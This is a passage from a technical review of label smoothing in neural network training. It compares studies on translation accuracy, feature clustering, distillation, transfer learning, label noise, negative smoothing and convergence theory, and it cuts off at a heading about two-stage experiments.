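The family approaches the confidence penalty as s goes to 0 and label smoothing as s goes to 1. The tests were mainly on translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The table gives results for Transformer models, with smoothing strengths converted to α.

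| Regularizer | German–English, large data set | German–English, talks | French–English, talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 31.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
| Smoothing, tuned α (0.26, 0.33, 0.41) | 31.7 | 37.2 | 37.5 |
| Confidence penalty, tuned | 31.6 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| Best member of the family | 32.0 | 37.5 | 37.6 |

Tuning the strength mattered more than choosing between smoothing and the confidence penalty, and the usual α of 0.1 was too low on all three tasks. Meister and colleagues conclude that there is "nothing special about label smoothing". BLEU depended mainly on the average entropy of the trained model's predictions, rising with entropy up to a point and then falling. On a scale where 1 means one quantity fully determines the other, the information shared with BLEU was about 0.25 for entropy and only about 0.05 for s.

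Their own tests weaken the conclusion somewhat. At a given entropy, s still helped predict BLEU (p < 0.05). Near the smoothing end, performance began to fall at lower entropies and a narrower range of strengths gave good results, so smoothing was harder to tune. The direction of the divergence seems to have a small separate effect, at least in translation.

### Templates and clusters

Limiting confidence also changes the features a network learns. The logit for class k is the dot product of the features x in the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, with a weight vector w_k. Müller and colleagues treat w_k as a template for the class, because

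‖x − w_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x·w_k + ‖w_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the templates usually have similar lengths, so a larger logit means that x is closer to the template. If the lengths are equal, the gap between two logits is half the difference between the squared distances. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the best gap of 4.51 means the squared distance to each wrong template should exceed the squared distance to the right one by 9.02. Smoothing thus pulls an example towards its own template and keeps it equally far from all the others, whereas hard targets allow those other distances to differ.

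To see whether real networks do this, Müller and colleagues chose three classes at a time and projected their examples onto the plane through the three templates. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, airplanes, cars and birds formed broad clusters with hard targets. With α = 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and lay at the corners of a regular triangle. ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and Inception-v4 on ImageNet showed the same change. On validation images, the CIFAR-100 clusters were looser and spread towards the centre, so confidence could still vary between new predictions despite the tight training clusters.

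With hard targets, plots of the network's features showed two breeds of poodle at varying distances from a fish, the tench, so the features contained information about how much each poodle resembled a tench. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc at an almost constant distance from the tench, and that information was nearly gone. The plots cover only a few hand-picked classes, but measurements over whole data sets also show tighter clusters.

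### Distillation as a test of lost information

Distillation depends on this kind of information because the student network also learns how its teacher divides the small remaining probability among the wrong classes. If smoothing makes that division nearly identical for every example of a class, the student learns little from it beyond the label.

Müller and colleagues first noticed the problem on MNIST.

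| Teacher's training | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets and dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
| Smoothing, no dropout | 0.59% | 0.91% |

The better teacher produced the worse student, but the teachers differed in dropout as well as smoothing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. The difference between the students is also small in absolute terms. They made 74 and 91 mistakes on 10,000 test digits, a gap of about 1.3 standard errors if their mistakes were unrelated, and more if they mostly failed on the same digits.

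A second experiment on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence. AlexNet students learned from the outputs of ResNet-56 teachers, without the labels, with five seeds per setting. Smoothing made the teachers more accurate, but the students of these smoothed teachers did no better than AlexNets trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse. The students of hard-target teachers beat that baseline at every temperature from 1 to 16. However, Müller and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 for the smoothed teachers, and temperature seems to matter. According to Zhou and colleagues, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2022) found that a smoothed teacher can notably improve distillation at low temperatures.

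Müller and colleagues also estimated the loss of information directly. They took 600 training images from two classes and asked how well the difference between the two logits identified the image. The estimate would be ln 600 (about 6.4) if the difference identified each image perfectly and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it revealed only the class. It rose early in training and then declined, especially with smoothing, and ended slightly above ln 2. The estimate assumes a bell-shaped distribution for the logit difference, so its values are approximate, but the decline agrees with the cluster plots.

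### Neural collapse

Networks trained on hard targets also develop tight, evenly spaced clusters if training continues long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this neural collapse. The features of each class move towards their average, the class averages spread out as evenly as possible, and each template lines up with its class average.

In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured all three parts in ResNets trained for 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another ten-class image set. With label smoothing at α = 0.05, the clusters became tight and evenly spaced sooner than with hard targets, and ended up tighter and more evenly spaced. Training and test errors also fell faster. Templates aligned with class averages about equally well either way. Among networks with equally tight clusters, those trained with label smoothing had more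 even spacing. This fits the smoothed loss, which is lowest when all the wrong classes have the same probability.

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* reports a similar tightening on ImageNet. The spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, fell from 21.2 with hard targets to 9.0 with smoothing.

To explain their results, Guo, Ross and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which training can place each example's features anywhere. Their solution applies to balanced classes, with at least as many features as classes and with weight decay on both templates and features. It implies a logit gap of

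gap = ln(1 + K/(α + c) − K), where c = √(K N λ_W λ_H)

N is the number of training examples, and λ_W and λ_H are the strengths of weight decay on the templates and features. Without weight decay, c is zero and the formula gives the best gap for label smoothing alone. If α + c reaches 1, all the logits shrink to zero.

Weight decay and smoothing enter the formula only through their sum, so in this model weight decay has the same effect on the gap as extra smoothing. This is also why adding one may achieve little when the other is already strong. With ten classes, raising α from 0 to 0.05 cuts the gap from 6.90 to 5.06 when c = 0.01, but only from 4.51 to 4.05 when c = 0.1. Real networks cannot place features freely, but when measured, their templates and average features also became shorter as α rose.

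Guo, Ross and colleagues also proved that, in the simplified model, smoothing gives the loss a smaller condition number near the best solution than hard targets do. The condition number is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest, and gradient descent usually converges faster when this ratio is smaller. The result holds both for the templates with the features held fixed and for the features with the templates held fixed. It applies only near the solution and does not show that the network classifies new images better.

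They suggest that spacing classes evenly helps accuracy, while clustering each class too tightly amounts to overfitting. But smoothing increases both evenness and tightness, so this explanation works only if the benefit of even spacing outweighs the harm from tightness. Their experiments didn't vary one while holding the other fixed.

### The cost for new tasks

A network trained on ImageNet often serves as a starting point for other tasks. If smoothing removes differences within classes, the network's features should be less useful for a new task that depends on those differences. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019) had already found that features from networks trained with smoothing or dropout transferred less well.

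Kornblith and colleagues later connected this effect to clustering. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each of nine losses or regularizers, froze the networks, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the features for each new task. They measured class separation as

separation = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

Distance here depends on the angle between feature vectors. A value near 1 means that the feature vectors of examples in the same class point in almost the same direction. The table shows six of the nine methods and two of the eight new tasks. The logit penalty keeps all logits small, and cosine softmax uses only the angles between features and templates.

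| Training method | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Accuracy on car models | Accuracy on pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

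Smoothing raised accuracy by 0.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 5.5 points on classifying car models. The losses on most other tasks were smaller, such as 1.9 points on food and 0.8 on CIFAR-10. Across the nine methods, greater separation was correlated with lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). Pets were the exception, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, so the features that smoothing preserves are the ones needed for those breeds in the new task.

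Label smoothing is a poor choice for someone who plans to reuse frozen features, but it makes little difference if the whole network is fine-tuned on the new task. Average accuracy after fine-tuning was 86.2% for hard targets and 86.3% for smoothing. The choice of loss had mainly changed the last few layers, which fine-tuning alters substantially anyway.

### Does smoothing reinforce mistakes?

Zhou and colleagues argue that smoothing combines a useful regularizer with a harmful side effect. The term that smoothing adds to the ordinary loss, α × (z_y − average logit), can be split according to which logits lie below z_y and which lie above it:

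added term = (α/K) × [sum of (z_y − z_m) over lower logits] + (α/K) × [sum of (z_y − z_n) over higher logits]

This split is exact. The first sum penalizes large leads for the labelled class. The second is zero when the network ranks that class first. When the network is wrong, the second sum is negative and decreases as the wrong classes' lead grows, so it rewards larger mistakes. Zhou and colleagues call this effect error amplification. Their alternative, MaxSup, penalizes the gap between the highest logit and the average logit, whichever class has the highest.

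The name can mislead because the ordinary loss still pushes the other way. Suppose an ImageNet classifier assigns a probability of 0.2 to the true class and 0.6 to a wrong class. With α = 0.1, the gradients are as follows.

| Loss | Upward push on the true logit | Downward push on the wrong logit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Label smoothing | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| MaxSup | 0.800 | 0.700 |

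Label smoothing weakens the correction on a misclassified image but does not reverse it. Training still raises the correct class's logit whenever that class's probability is below the target of about 0.9, and on a misclassified image that probability can't exceed 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues tested the two parts separately on ImageNet with DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer. Accuracy was 74.21% with hard targets, 75.91% with smoothing, 75.98% with only the first sum and 76.12% with MaxSup. With only the second sum, it fell to 73.63%.

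That last figure overstates the harm. Label smoothing divides the second sum by the number of classes, 1,000, but in the test Zhou and colleagues divided it by the number of logits above the true one. If three classes outranked the true class, the term was about 333 times as strong as in ordinary smoothing. It is fairer to compare full smoothing with the first sum alone, and these differ by 0.07 points. That is less than the standard deviation of 0.16 points among smoothed runs in a similar experiment, so the side effect does not clearly reduce accuracy.

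MaxSup did better in their larger comparisons. ResNet-50, for example, reached 76.41% with hard targets, 76.91% with smoothing and 77.69% with MaxSup. These runs raised α during training, so they don't test fixed-strength smoothing. The hard-target figures are also puzzling. ResNet-101 was less accurate than the smaller ResNet-50. A second recipe used 90 epochs instead of 200 and a different learning-rate schedule, yet its hard-target accuracies were within 0.04 points of the first recipe's on all four networks.

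Zhou and colleagues first report that smoothing lowered the transfer accuracy of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 from 81.4% to 74.6%, compared with 81.0% for MaxSup. When they searched a wider range of settings for the classifier, accuracy was 91.7% without smoothing, 90.1% with smoothing and 91.0% with MaxSup. The loss from smoothing shrank from 6.8 points to 1.6, so most of the original difference came from a poorly tuned classifier. On bird species, though, a well-tuned classifier still lost 5.7 points with smoothing and 2.9 with MaxSup.

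In these networks, MaxSup produced greater class separation than label smoothing on the training images (0.519 compared with 0.469), yet its features transferred better, so greater separation does not always come with worse transfer. MaxSup kept more spread within each class and also moved the classes further apart. Transfer may therefore depend more on the absolute spread within classes than on the ratio of that spread to the overall spread.

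### Tightness and accuracy

If tighter clusters explain the gains, accuracy should rise where clusters tighten and stay the same where they don't. Müller and colleagues' plots show tighter clusters in all three image classifiers, but, contrary to this prediction, only ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 became more accurate.

Kornblith and colleagues provide more evidence that tighter clusters are neither enough to raise accuracy nor necessary for it. Squared error gave the greatest separation of the nine methods but no significant gain in accuracy over hard targets. When they varied a setting of cosine softmax that controls separation, accuracy levelled off at about 77.6% while separation kept rising, from 0.56 to 0.77. AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image alterations, raised the accuracy of hard-target networks from 77.0% to 77.7% but left separation almost unchanged, at 0.353.

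Other results in the same study support a weaker version of the explanation. Every method that significantly improved on hard targets also increased separation. Combining several of these methods brought no further gain, but adding AutoAugment did. This suggests that smoothing, dropout and the other changes to the final layers share a mechanism, and that a network needs only a moderate amount of it. How much more a network needs would then depend on its other regularization and its training data, including how many labels are wrong.

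## Wrong labels in the training data as an explanation

When a training label is wrong, a hard target pushes the network towards full confidence in the wrong class. Label smoothing limits that push, so it may help most when many labels are wrong. *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) notes that smoothing could also plausibly hurt, because on average it has the same effect as replacing some labels at random, which would add to the existing noise. The paper's experiments favoured smoothing, but later studies disagree about whether the best strength rises or falls as the share of wrong labels grows.

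### Smoothing and loss correction

Most of these studies add symmetric noise to a clean training set. Each label changes with probability e to one of the other classes, chosen uniformly at random. With two classes, the average label puts 1 − e on the true class and e on the other. A smoothed target puts 1 − α/2 on the labelled class and α/2 on the other, so noise at rate e gives the same average target as smoothing with α = 2e. With K classes, the matching α is Ke/(K − 1).

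If researchers know the noise rate, they can choose targets that cancel the noise on average. This method is called backward correction. For symmetric noise, with α set to the matching strength, it uses

corrected target = (one-hot − α × uniform) / (1 − α)

With two classes and e = 0.2, α is 0.4, and the corrected target is 1.33 for the labelled class and −0.33 for the other. Since 80% of the labels are right, the average target for the true class is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, as it would be without noise. Backward correction subtracts a share of the uniform distribution and smoothing adds a share, so smoothing appears to make the problem worse.

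Lukasik and colleagues compared the two on images with 20% symmetric noise in the training labels and none in the test labels. They also tested forward correction, which keeps the label unchanged and applies the noise model to the network's predicted probabilities before computing the loss. The table shows accuracy in per cent with α = 0.1, averaged over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 |
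|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 80.44 ± 0.63 | 77.98 ± 0.24 | 57.06 ± 0.38 | 54.93 ± 0.37 |
| Smoothing | 83.95 ± 0.18 | 80.98 ± 0.48 | 60.70 ± 0.28 | 59.04 ± 0.53 |
| Forward correction | 80.78 ± 0.42 | 79.66 ± 0.26 | 61.29 ± 0.38 | 60.00 ± 0.31 |
| Backward correction | 77.23 ± 0.72 | 77.32 ± 0.35 | 53.91 ± 0.40 | 52.25 ± 0.51 |

Smoothing raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, several times the typical gain on the standard versions of these data sets. Backward correction, which is right on average, did worse than no correction. This may be partly because α = 0.1 is only about half the strength that matches 20% noise. With much larger α, backward correction beat hard targets and forward correction generally gave the best accuracy.

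Label smoothing improved accuracy less on ImageNet with 20% label noise than on CIFAR-100 with heavier noise, where the best α was well above the usual 0.1. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 70.86% with hard targets to 71.55% with α = 0.2, then fell to 70.59% with α = 0.6. Forward correction reached 73.35%. These results are averages over three runs.

| Smoothing strength α | Accuracy with 40% wrong labels | Accuracy with 60% wrong labels |
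|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard targets) | 50.67 | 37.58 |
| 0.2 | 52.86 | 39.43 |
| 0.4 | 55.90 | 42.39 |
| 0.6 | 56.49 | 44.38 |
| 0.8 | 54.98 | 42.35 |

Lukasik and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images into correctly and wrongly labelled ones to see where the gains came from. With hard targets, ResNet-32 copied the wrong training label for only 17.9% of the mislabelled images and found the true class for 39.9%. Smoothing with α = 0.2 cut the first figure to 8.3% and raised the second to 53.0%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images also rose, from 86.8% to 88.3%.

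The same strength made calibration worse. ECE was 0.111 with hard targets, 0.108 with α = 0.1 and 0.156 with α = 0.2.

Label noise also changed the result for distillation. Müller and colleagues had found that smoothing a teacher could harm its student when the labels were clean. With 20% noise on CIFAR-100, smoothing the teacher with α = 0.1 raised the student's accuracy from 63.98% to 64.48% for ResNet-32 and from 64.31% to 65.63% for ResNet-56. The reported gains on CIFAR-10 are much larger, at 6.5 and 9.1 points. However, the average CIFAR-10 accuracies given for students of hard-target teachers are identical to those for networks trained without a teacher, so they may not come from distillation, which makes the CIFAR-100 results safer evidence.

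### Shrinkage

Lukasik and colleagues explain the gains by treating smoothing as a regularizer. The uniform part of the smoothed loss doesn't depend on the labels, so wrong labels cannot distort it. They prove that in a linear classifier this part is lowest when all the weights are zero, so smoothing pulls the weights towards zero.

An example with two clusters of points in a plane illustrates how label smoothing can help when some labels are wrong. Relabelling 5% of the negative points as positive moved the boundary found by logistic regression towards the negative cluster. Smoothing moved it back towards the best position, as did an ordinary penalty on the squared weights.

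Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because shrinking all the weights equally leaves every predicted class unchanged. To improve accuracy, smoothing also has to change the weights relative to one another. Lukasik and colleagues say the exact relationship between smoothing and shrinkage is still an open question, and they don't claim that the linear analysis explains deep networks.

Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021), in *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise*, propose a link between small logits and resistance to noise. They start from symmetric losses, whose sum over all K possible labels is the same for every prediction. Write ℓ for the loss with the true label and S for that constant sum. With symmetric noise, the average loss is

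(1 − e)ℓ + e(S − ℓ)/(K − 1) = (1 − Ke/(K − 1))ℓ + constant

As long as the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of ℓ is positive, so the model with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss.

Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, but it is nearly so when all the logits are close to zero. It is then approximately ln K plus the average logit minus the labelled class's logit, and this approximation sums to a constant over all labels. Smoothing strong enough to keep the logits near zero should therefore make training less sensitive to symmetric noise.

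The argument only loosely fits the benefit of strong smoothing on CIFAR-100. With α = 0.6 and 100 classes, the best logit gap is still 4.2, which makes the labelled class about 68 times as probable as any other, so the approximation is poor. Shoham and colleagues only sketch how their proof would extend to label smoothing and report no experiments.

### Memorized labels favour stronger smoothing

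Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, derive the best smoothing strength from the noise rate. They assume that the network trains until it reproduces every smoothed target exactly, including those built on wrong labels. For two equally common classes, a is the share of correct labels and p is the target probability for the labelled class.

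If an example's label is correct, the network gives the true class probability p, and its loss against the true label is −ln p. If the label is wrong, the network gives p to the wrong class and only 1 − p to the true one, for a loss of −ln(1 − p). Averaging over both kinds of example gives

clean loss = −a ln p − (1 − a) ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives a/p = (1 − a)/(1 − p), so the loss is lowest at p = a. The best target probability equals the share of labels that are correct.

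Suppose 80% of the labels are correct and the network gives each labelled class a probability of p. The average loss against the true classes is 0.500 at p = 0.8 and 0.640 at p = 0.95. With hard targets, p is 1 and the loss is infinite, because the network has given some true classes a probability of zero.

With two classes, p = 1 − α/2, so α = 2(1 − p). The best p of 0.8 corresponds to α = 0.4, and p = 0.95 corresponds to the usual α = 0.1. For K classes with symmetric noise, the best p is still a, and α = K(1 − p)/(K − 1). With ten classes and 20% wrong labels, that gives α = 0.22. In both cases the best α matches the noise, so it rises as more labels are wrong.

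If the test labels contain the same kind of errors, the best smoothing strength is higher still. For two classes, the best p becomes a² + (1 − a)², the probability that two independently corrupted labels agree. At a = 0.8, this gives p = 0.68, which corresponds to α = 0.64.

The formula approximates the loss on new inputs with the loss on the training inputs, scored against their true labels. Chen and colleagues justify this approximation with a standard bound for large samples, but such bounds are usually weak for networks that can memorize arbitrary labels. Their experiments support it better. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, trying to get as close to convergence as possible. Across many noise rates and values of p, the measured test loss was close to the predicted loss in trend and size.

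The result concerns log loss (the same quantity as NLL), not accuracy. For any p above 0.5, a two-class network that memorizes its targets predicts the training label, even if that label is wrong. Changing p within that range changes the network's confidence but not its predicted classes.

Chen and colleagues found that accuracy indeed behaved differently from loss. On MNIST, accuracy was highest at a smaller p, meaning stronger smoothing, than the p that minimized loss. When at least 15% of the labels were wrong, test error had two low points as p varied, the lower one with strong smoothing and the other with hard targets. Weak smoothing, with p around 0.9 or 0.95, helped only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. With more wrong labels, it lowered accuracy by up to 8 points compared with hard targets.

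This conflicts with the gains of 3 to 4 points that Lukasik and colleagues found using α = 0.1 at 20% noise. The data sets differed, and Lukasik and colleagues used weight decay, so their networks may have memorized less. Neither group varied these conditions to see which mattered. Chen and colleagues also saw no clear relationship between p and accuracy at the point where early stopping would have ended training. They suggest that smoothing may be unnecessary with early stopping.

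### Averaged labels favour weaker smoothing

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) reach the opposite conclusion in *To Smooth or Not?* by looking at the average training target. Let r* be the smoothing strength that gives the best results when all the training labels are correct. The goal is to choose a strength α for the noisy labels that gives the same average target as r* does with clean labels.

With two classes, noise at rate e already acts like smoothing of strength 2e. Smoothing with α on top multiplies the weight left on the true label by 1 − α, so the average target matches the desired one when

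(1 − 2e)(1 − α) = 1 − r*

best strength = (r* − 2e)/(1 − 2e)

Suppose r* is 0.1. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the best smoothing strength is (0.1 − 0.04)/0.96 = 0.0625. If 5% are wrong, the noise provides all the smoothing needed, so hard targets are best. If 20% are wrong, the formula gives (0.1 − 0.4)/0.6 = −0.5.

A negative smoothing strength sets the target above 1 for the labelled class and below 0 for the rest. With two classes and a strength of −0.5, the targets are 1.25 and −0.25. The network still outputs ordinary probabilities, but the loss pushes the probability of the other class lower than a hard target would. If 80% of the labels are correct, the average target for the true class is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95, the same as with clean labels and a strength of 0.1.

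When r* = 0, this is equivalent to backward correction. For K classes, replacing 2e with Ke/(K − 1) gives the corresponding formula. But if the noise rate differs between classes, no single smoothing strength cancels the noise. The best strength for one class gives the model the wrong level of confidence in another.

Wei and colleagues tested the formula on AG News, a set of news texts in four categories. They took r* to be 0 because hard targets were best on the clean data. The table shows accuracy in per cent, but no measure of spread between runs.

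| Wrong labels | Smoothing, α = 0.2 | Hard targets | Strength from the formula | Accuracy at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.79 | 88.20 | 0 | 88.20 |
| 10% | 86.99 | 87.79 | −0.15 | 88.00 |
| 20% | 85.67 | 86.80 | −0.36 | 87.75 |
| 30% | 83.47 | 85.24 | −0.67 | 87.21 |
| 40% | 81.04 | 82.39 | −1.14 | 86.43 |

The formula gave the best of the ten strengths tested at every noise level except 30%, where −0.6 was better by 0.05 points. At 40%, it gave the most negative strength tested, so an even more negative one might have done better. Ordinary smoothing reduced accuracy at every noise level, unlike in the image experiments of Lukasik and colleagues.

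### Why negative smoothing needs a warm-up

A negative target makes the loss unbounded below. On a single two-class example with a strength of −0.5, the loss is −1.25 ln p + 0.25 ln(1 − p), where p here is the predicted probability of the labelled class. As p approaches 1, the second term falls without limit. If the network can't distinguish similar inputs that have conflicting labels, their losses average out and keep confidence finite. If it can fit each label separately, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident in all of them, including the wrong ones.

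Wei and colleagues' results on Waveform, a small two-class data set, show both outcomes. With hard targets and clean labels, the average loss was 0.18. With 10% label noise and the smoothing strength of −0.25 that the formula gives, it was 0.20, close to the clean value as the theory predicts. With the same strength and no label noise, the loss was −37.

On larger image data, Wei and colleagues therefore tried two procedures and kept whichever worked better. They either trained with the chosen strength from the start, or first trained ResNet-34 on hard targets for 120 epochs and then switched to the chosen strength for 100 epochs at a very low learning rate. The table gives the best average accuracy among three positive strengths (0.4 to 0.8) and among six negative ones (−0.4 to −6).

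| Data set and type of noise | Wrong labels | Hard targets | Best ordinary smoothing | Best negative smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 0% | 91.44 | 93.05 | 93.55 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 20% | 85.08 | 88.88 | 88.94 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 40% | 80.42 | 82.11 | 84.52 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric | 60% | 75.34 | 74.21 | 77.42 |
| CIFAR-10, each class mistaken for the next | 20% | 88.32 | 90.49 | 89.70 |
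| CIFAR-10, each class mistaken for the next | 30% | 86.27 | 87.90 | 88.33 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 40% | 48.03 | 54.26 | 58.35 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric | 60% | 38.11 | 41.57 | 46.46 |

Negative smoothing has a clear advantage over ordinary smoothing under heavy symmetric noise, even allowing for the larger number of negative strengths tried. But the advantage depends on the warm-up. When Wei and colleagues trained without the warm-up on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, a strength of −0.4 gave 40.3% accuracy, while the three positive strengths gave 51.4% to 54.8%. With the warm-up, −0.4 reached 57.0%.

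The hard-target column probably understates the accuracy that hard targets can reach. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, accuracy is 48.0% at a strength of zero, compared with 54.3% at 0.4 and 56.9% at −0.4. A small change in strength shouldn't matter that much, so the two-stage procedure probably wasn't available for the hard-target runs. Some of the apparent gain from positive or negative smoothing may come from ending the main stage of training before the network fits many wrong labels.

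The formula's exact strengths also fit the results less well on CIFAR-10 than on AG News. With ten classes and r* = 0, the formula gives −0.29, −0.8 and −2 for symmetric noise rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. The best tested strength was −6 at all three rates, though at 20% noise, accuracy varied little among strengths below −1.

Negative smoothing had a smaller advantage with human labelling errors than with symmetric noise, which is more regular. Its best result beat the best ordinary smoothing by 0.2 to 0.5 points on three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, by 0.8 points on Clothing1M (a large collection of clothing photographs), and by 2.8 points on human labels for CIFAR-100.

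### Memorization and the best strength

The two formulas lead to opposite recommendations because they are based on different assumptions about what the network learns. Chen and colleagues assume that it reproduces each individual label, so it is confidently wrong wherever the label was wrong, and smoothing limits the harm from those mistakes. Wei and colleagues assume that it learns the average label for similar inputs, so noise has already lowered its confidence in the true class, and smoothing lowers it further.

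Chen and colleagues try to minimize log loss on clean test data, while Wei and colleagues try to recover the classifier that training on clean labels with strength r* would have produced. The table compares both kinds of network by clean log loss, with two classes and 20% of the labels wrong.

| Smoothing strength | Loss if the network averages labels | Loss if it memorizes them |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.051 | infinite |
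| 0 (hard targets) | 0.223 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.261 | 0.640 |
| 0.4 | 0.386 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.478 | 0.526 |

Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, makes a related criticism of loss correction. The proof that loss correction works on average assumes that the network's prediction is independent of the noisy label given the true class. A network that has memorized the noisy label violates this assumption. Liu also analyses an intermediate case, in which the same or very similar inputs appear several times in the training set and the network memorizes how often each class appears among their labels.

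For example, suppose an input appears three times in a two-class task with 20% noise. If two of its three labels are right, full correction raises the probability of the true class from 0.67 to 0.78, while smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers it to 0.65. If only one is right, correction lowers the probability from 0.33 to 0.22, while smoothing raises it to 0.35. Most of the labels are wrong for about 10% of inputs that appear three times, but for only about 2% of those that appear nine times. Correction is therefore safer for common inputs, and smoothing is safer for rare ones or when noise is very heavy. The two methods differ only in the probabilities they produce, since neither changes which class is most probable.

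Chen and colleagues measured the loss of networks trained close to convergence, and their measurements are good evidence for the memorizing case. The AG News and Waveform results fit the averaging case. The CIFAR-100 network that Lukasik and colleagues examined does not fit either case well, since it copied only 18% of the wrong labels but still gained from smoothing. Smoothing changed which classes scored highest in that network, and neither formula explains this change.

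### Gains on nearly clean data

The two theories also don't explain why smoothing sometimes improves accuracy on standard data sets, where most labels are presumably right. In Chen and colleagues' formula, α = 0.1 is best for log loss only if about 10% of the labels are wrong in a data set with many classes, or 5% in one with two. If no labels are wrong, the best α is zero. Chen and colleagues leave open whether smoothing can help without label noise, and if so, why.

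Wei and colleagues include any such benefit in r*, the best smoothing strength on clean data, which they take from experiments. It was 0.8 on Splice, a small two-class data set, about 0 on Waveform and −0.4 on CIFAR-10. Their formula shows how noise should shift the best strength away from r*, but it doesn't explain what determines r* itself.

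## Faster optimisation as an explanation

Xu and colleagues propose that label smoothing can also improve accuracy by speeding up training, so that a network gets further in a fixed number of epochs. They argue that smoothed targets can make individual training steps less noisy, but also bias their direction.

### Noise and bias in the gradient

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The difference between the batch gradient and the gradient over all the data is an error that slows training, because averaging it out requires a lower learning rate and more steps.

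Let F(w) be the hard-target loss with weights w, averaged over the whole data distribution, and ∇F(w) its gradient. Two average squared errors, each measured on single examples, define δ:

σ² = average of ‖hard-target gradient − ∇F(w)‖²

δσ² = average of ‖uniform-target gradient − ∇F(w)‖²

The smoothed gradient is a weighted average of the hard-target gradient, with weight 1 − α, and the uniform-target gradient, with weight α. If δ is small, this average may be less noisy than the hard-target gradient. Xu and colleagues call δσ² a variance, but it also includes a squared bias, because the expected uniform-target gradient generally differs from ∇F(w).

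Szegedy and colleagues described label smoothing as the average effect of randomly replacing some labels. Training on that average gives the same expected loss as drawing the labels at random but less variance in the gradient, so it reduces noise without adding bias. However, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) points out that drawing labels adds no variance when the target is one-hot. Ordinary hard-target training therefore has no such noise to remove, and any reduction relative to it has to come from changing the target.

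### The convergence result

The theorem assumes that hard-target gradients are right on average, that σ² and δ stay constant throughout training, and that ∇F changes at most L times as fast as the weights. It doesn't assume the loss is convex. The aim is to reach a point where the loss is almost flat, meaning that ‖∇F‖ is at most some small number ε. Reaching such a point is a measure of training progress, not of accuracy on new data.

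With a learning rate of 1/L and α = 1/(1 + δ), Xu and colleagues prove that over T steps from starting weights w₀

average of ‖∇F‖² ≤ 2L F(w₀)/T + 2δσ²

Only the first term shrinks as training continues. If δ is at most ε²/(4σ²), the second term is small enough to ignore and the number of steps needed grows as 1/ε². With hard targets, the noise term is σ²L times the learning rate, so the learning rate has to fall in proportion to ε² and the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving ε therefore takes 4 times as many steps with smoothing and 16 times as many without it. If δ is larger, the bound guarantees only that the average squared gradient stays below about 4δσ², however long training lasts, so smoothing may never reach ε.

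This suggests using smoothing early, when the true gradient is large and some bias does little harm, and hard targets later, when the bias would stop further progress. Xu and colleagues' two-stage algorithm does exactly this. Their analysis of it adds the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out bad local minima by requiring the gradient to be large wherever the loss is well above its minimum:

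2μ(F(w) − lowest F) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖²

Under this condition, the smoothed stage quickly brings the loss to within 2δσ²/μ of its minimum. The hard-target stage then needs a number of steps proportional to δ/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁴ when training uses hard targets throughout. Ignoring constants, if δ is 0.1, the hard-target stage needs a tenth as many steps as training with hard targets throughout. Xu and colleagues conclude that hard targets alone converge better if δ is 1 or more.

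The comparison is not quite fair, because the 1/ε⁴ bound for hard targets does not use the added condition. With that condition, each step at learning rate η would shrink the excess loss by a factor of 1 − ημ and add at most η²Lσ²/2 of noise, so the excess would settle near ηLσ²/(2μ). A learning rate proportional to ε² would make this small enough, and the number of steps would grow only as (1/ε²) ln(1/ε). Under equal assumptions, the two-stage method has the better guarantee only if δ is roughly as small as ε².

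### The two-stage experiments

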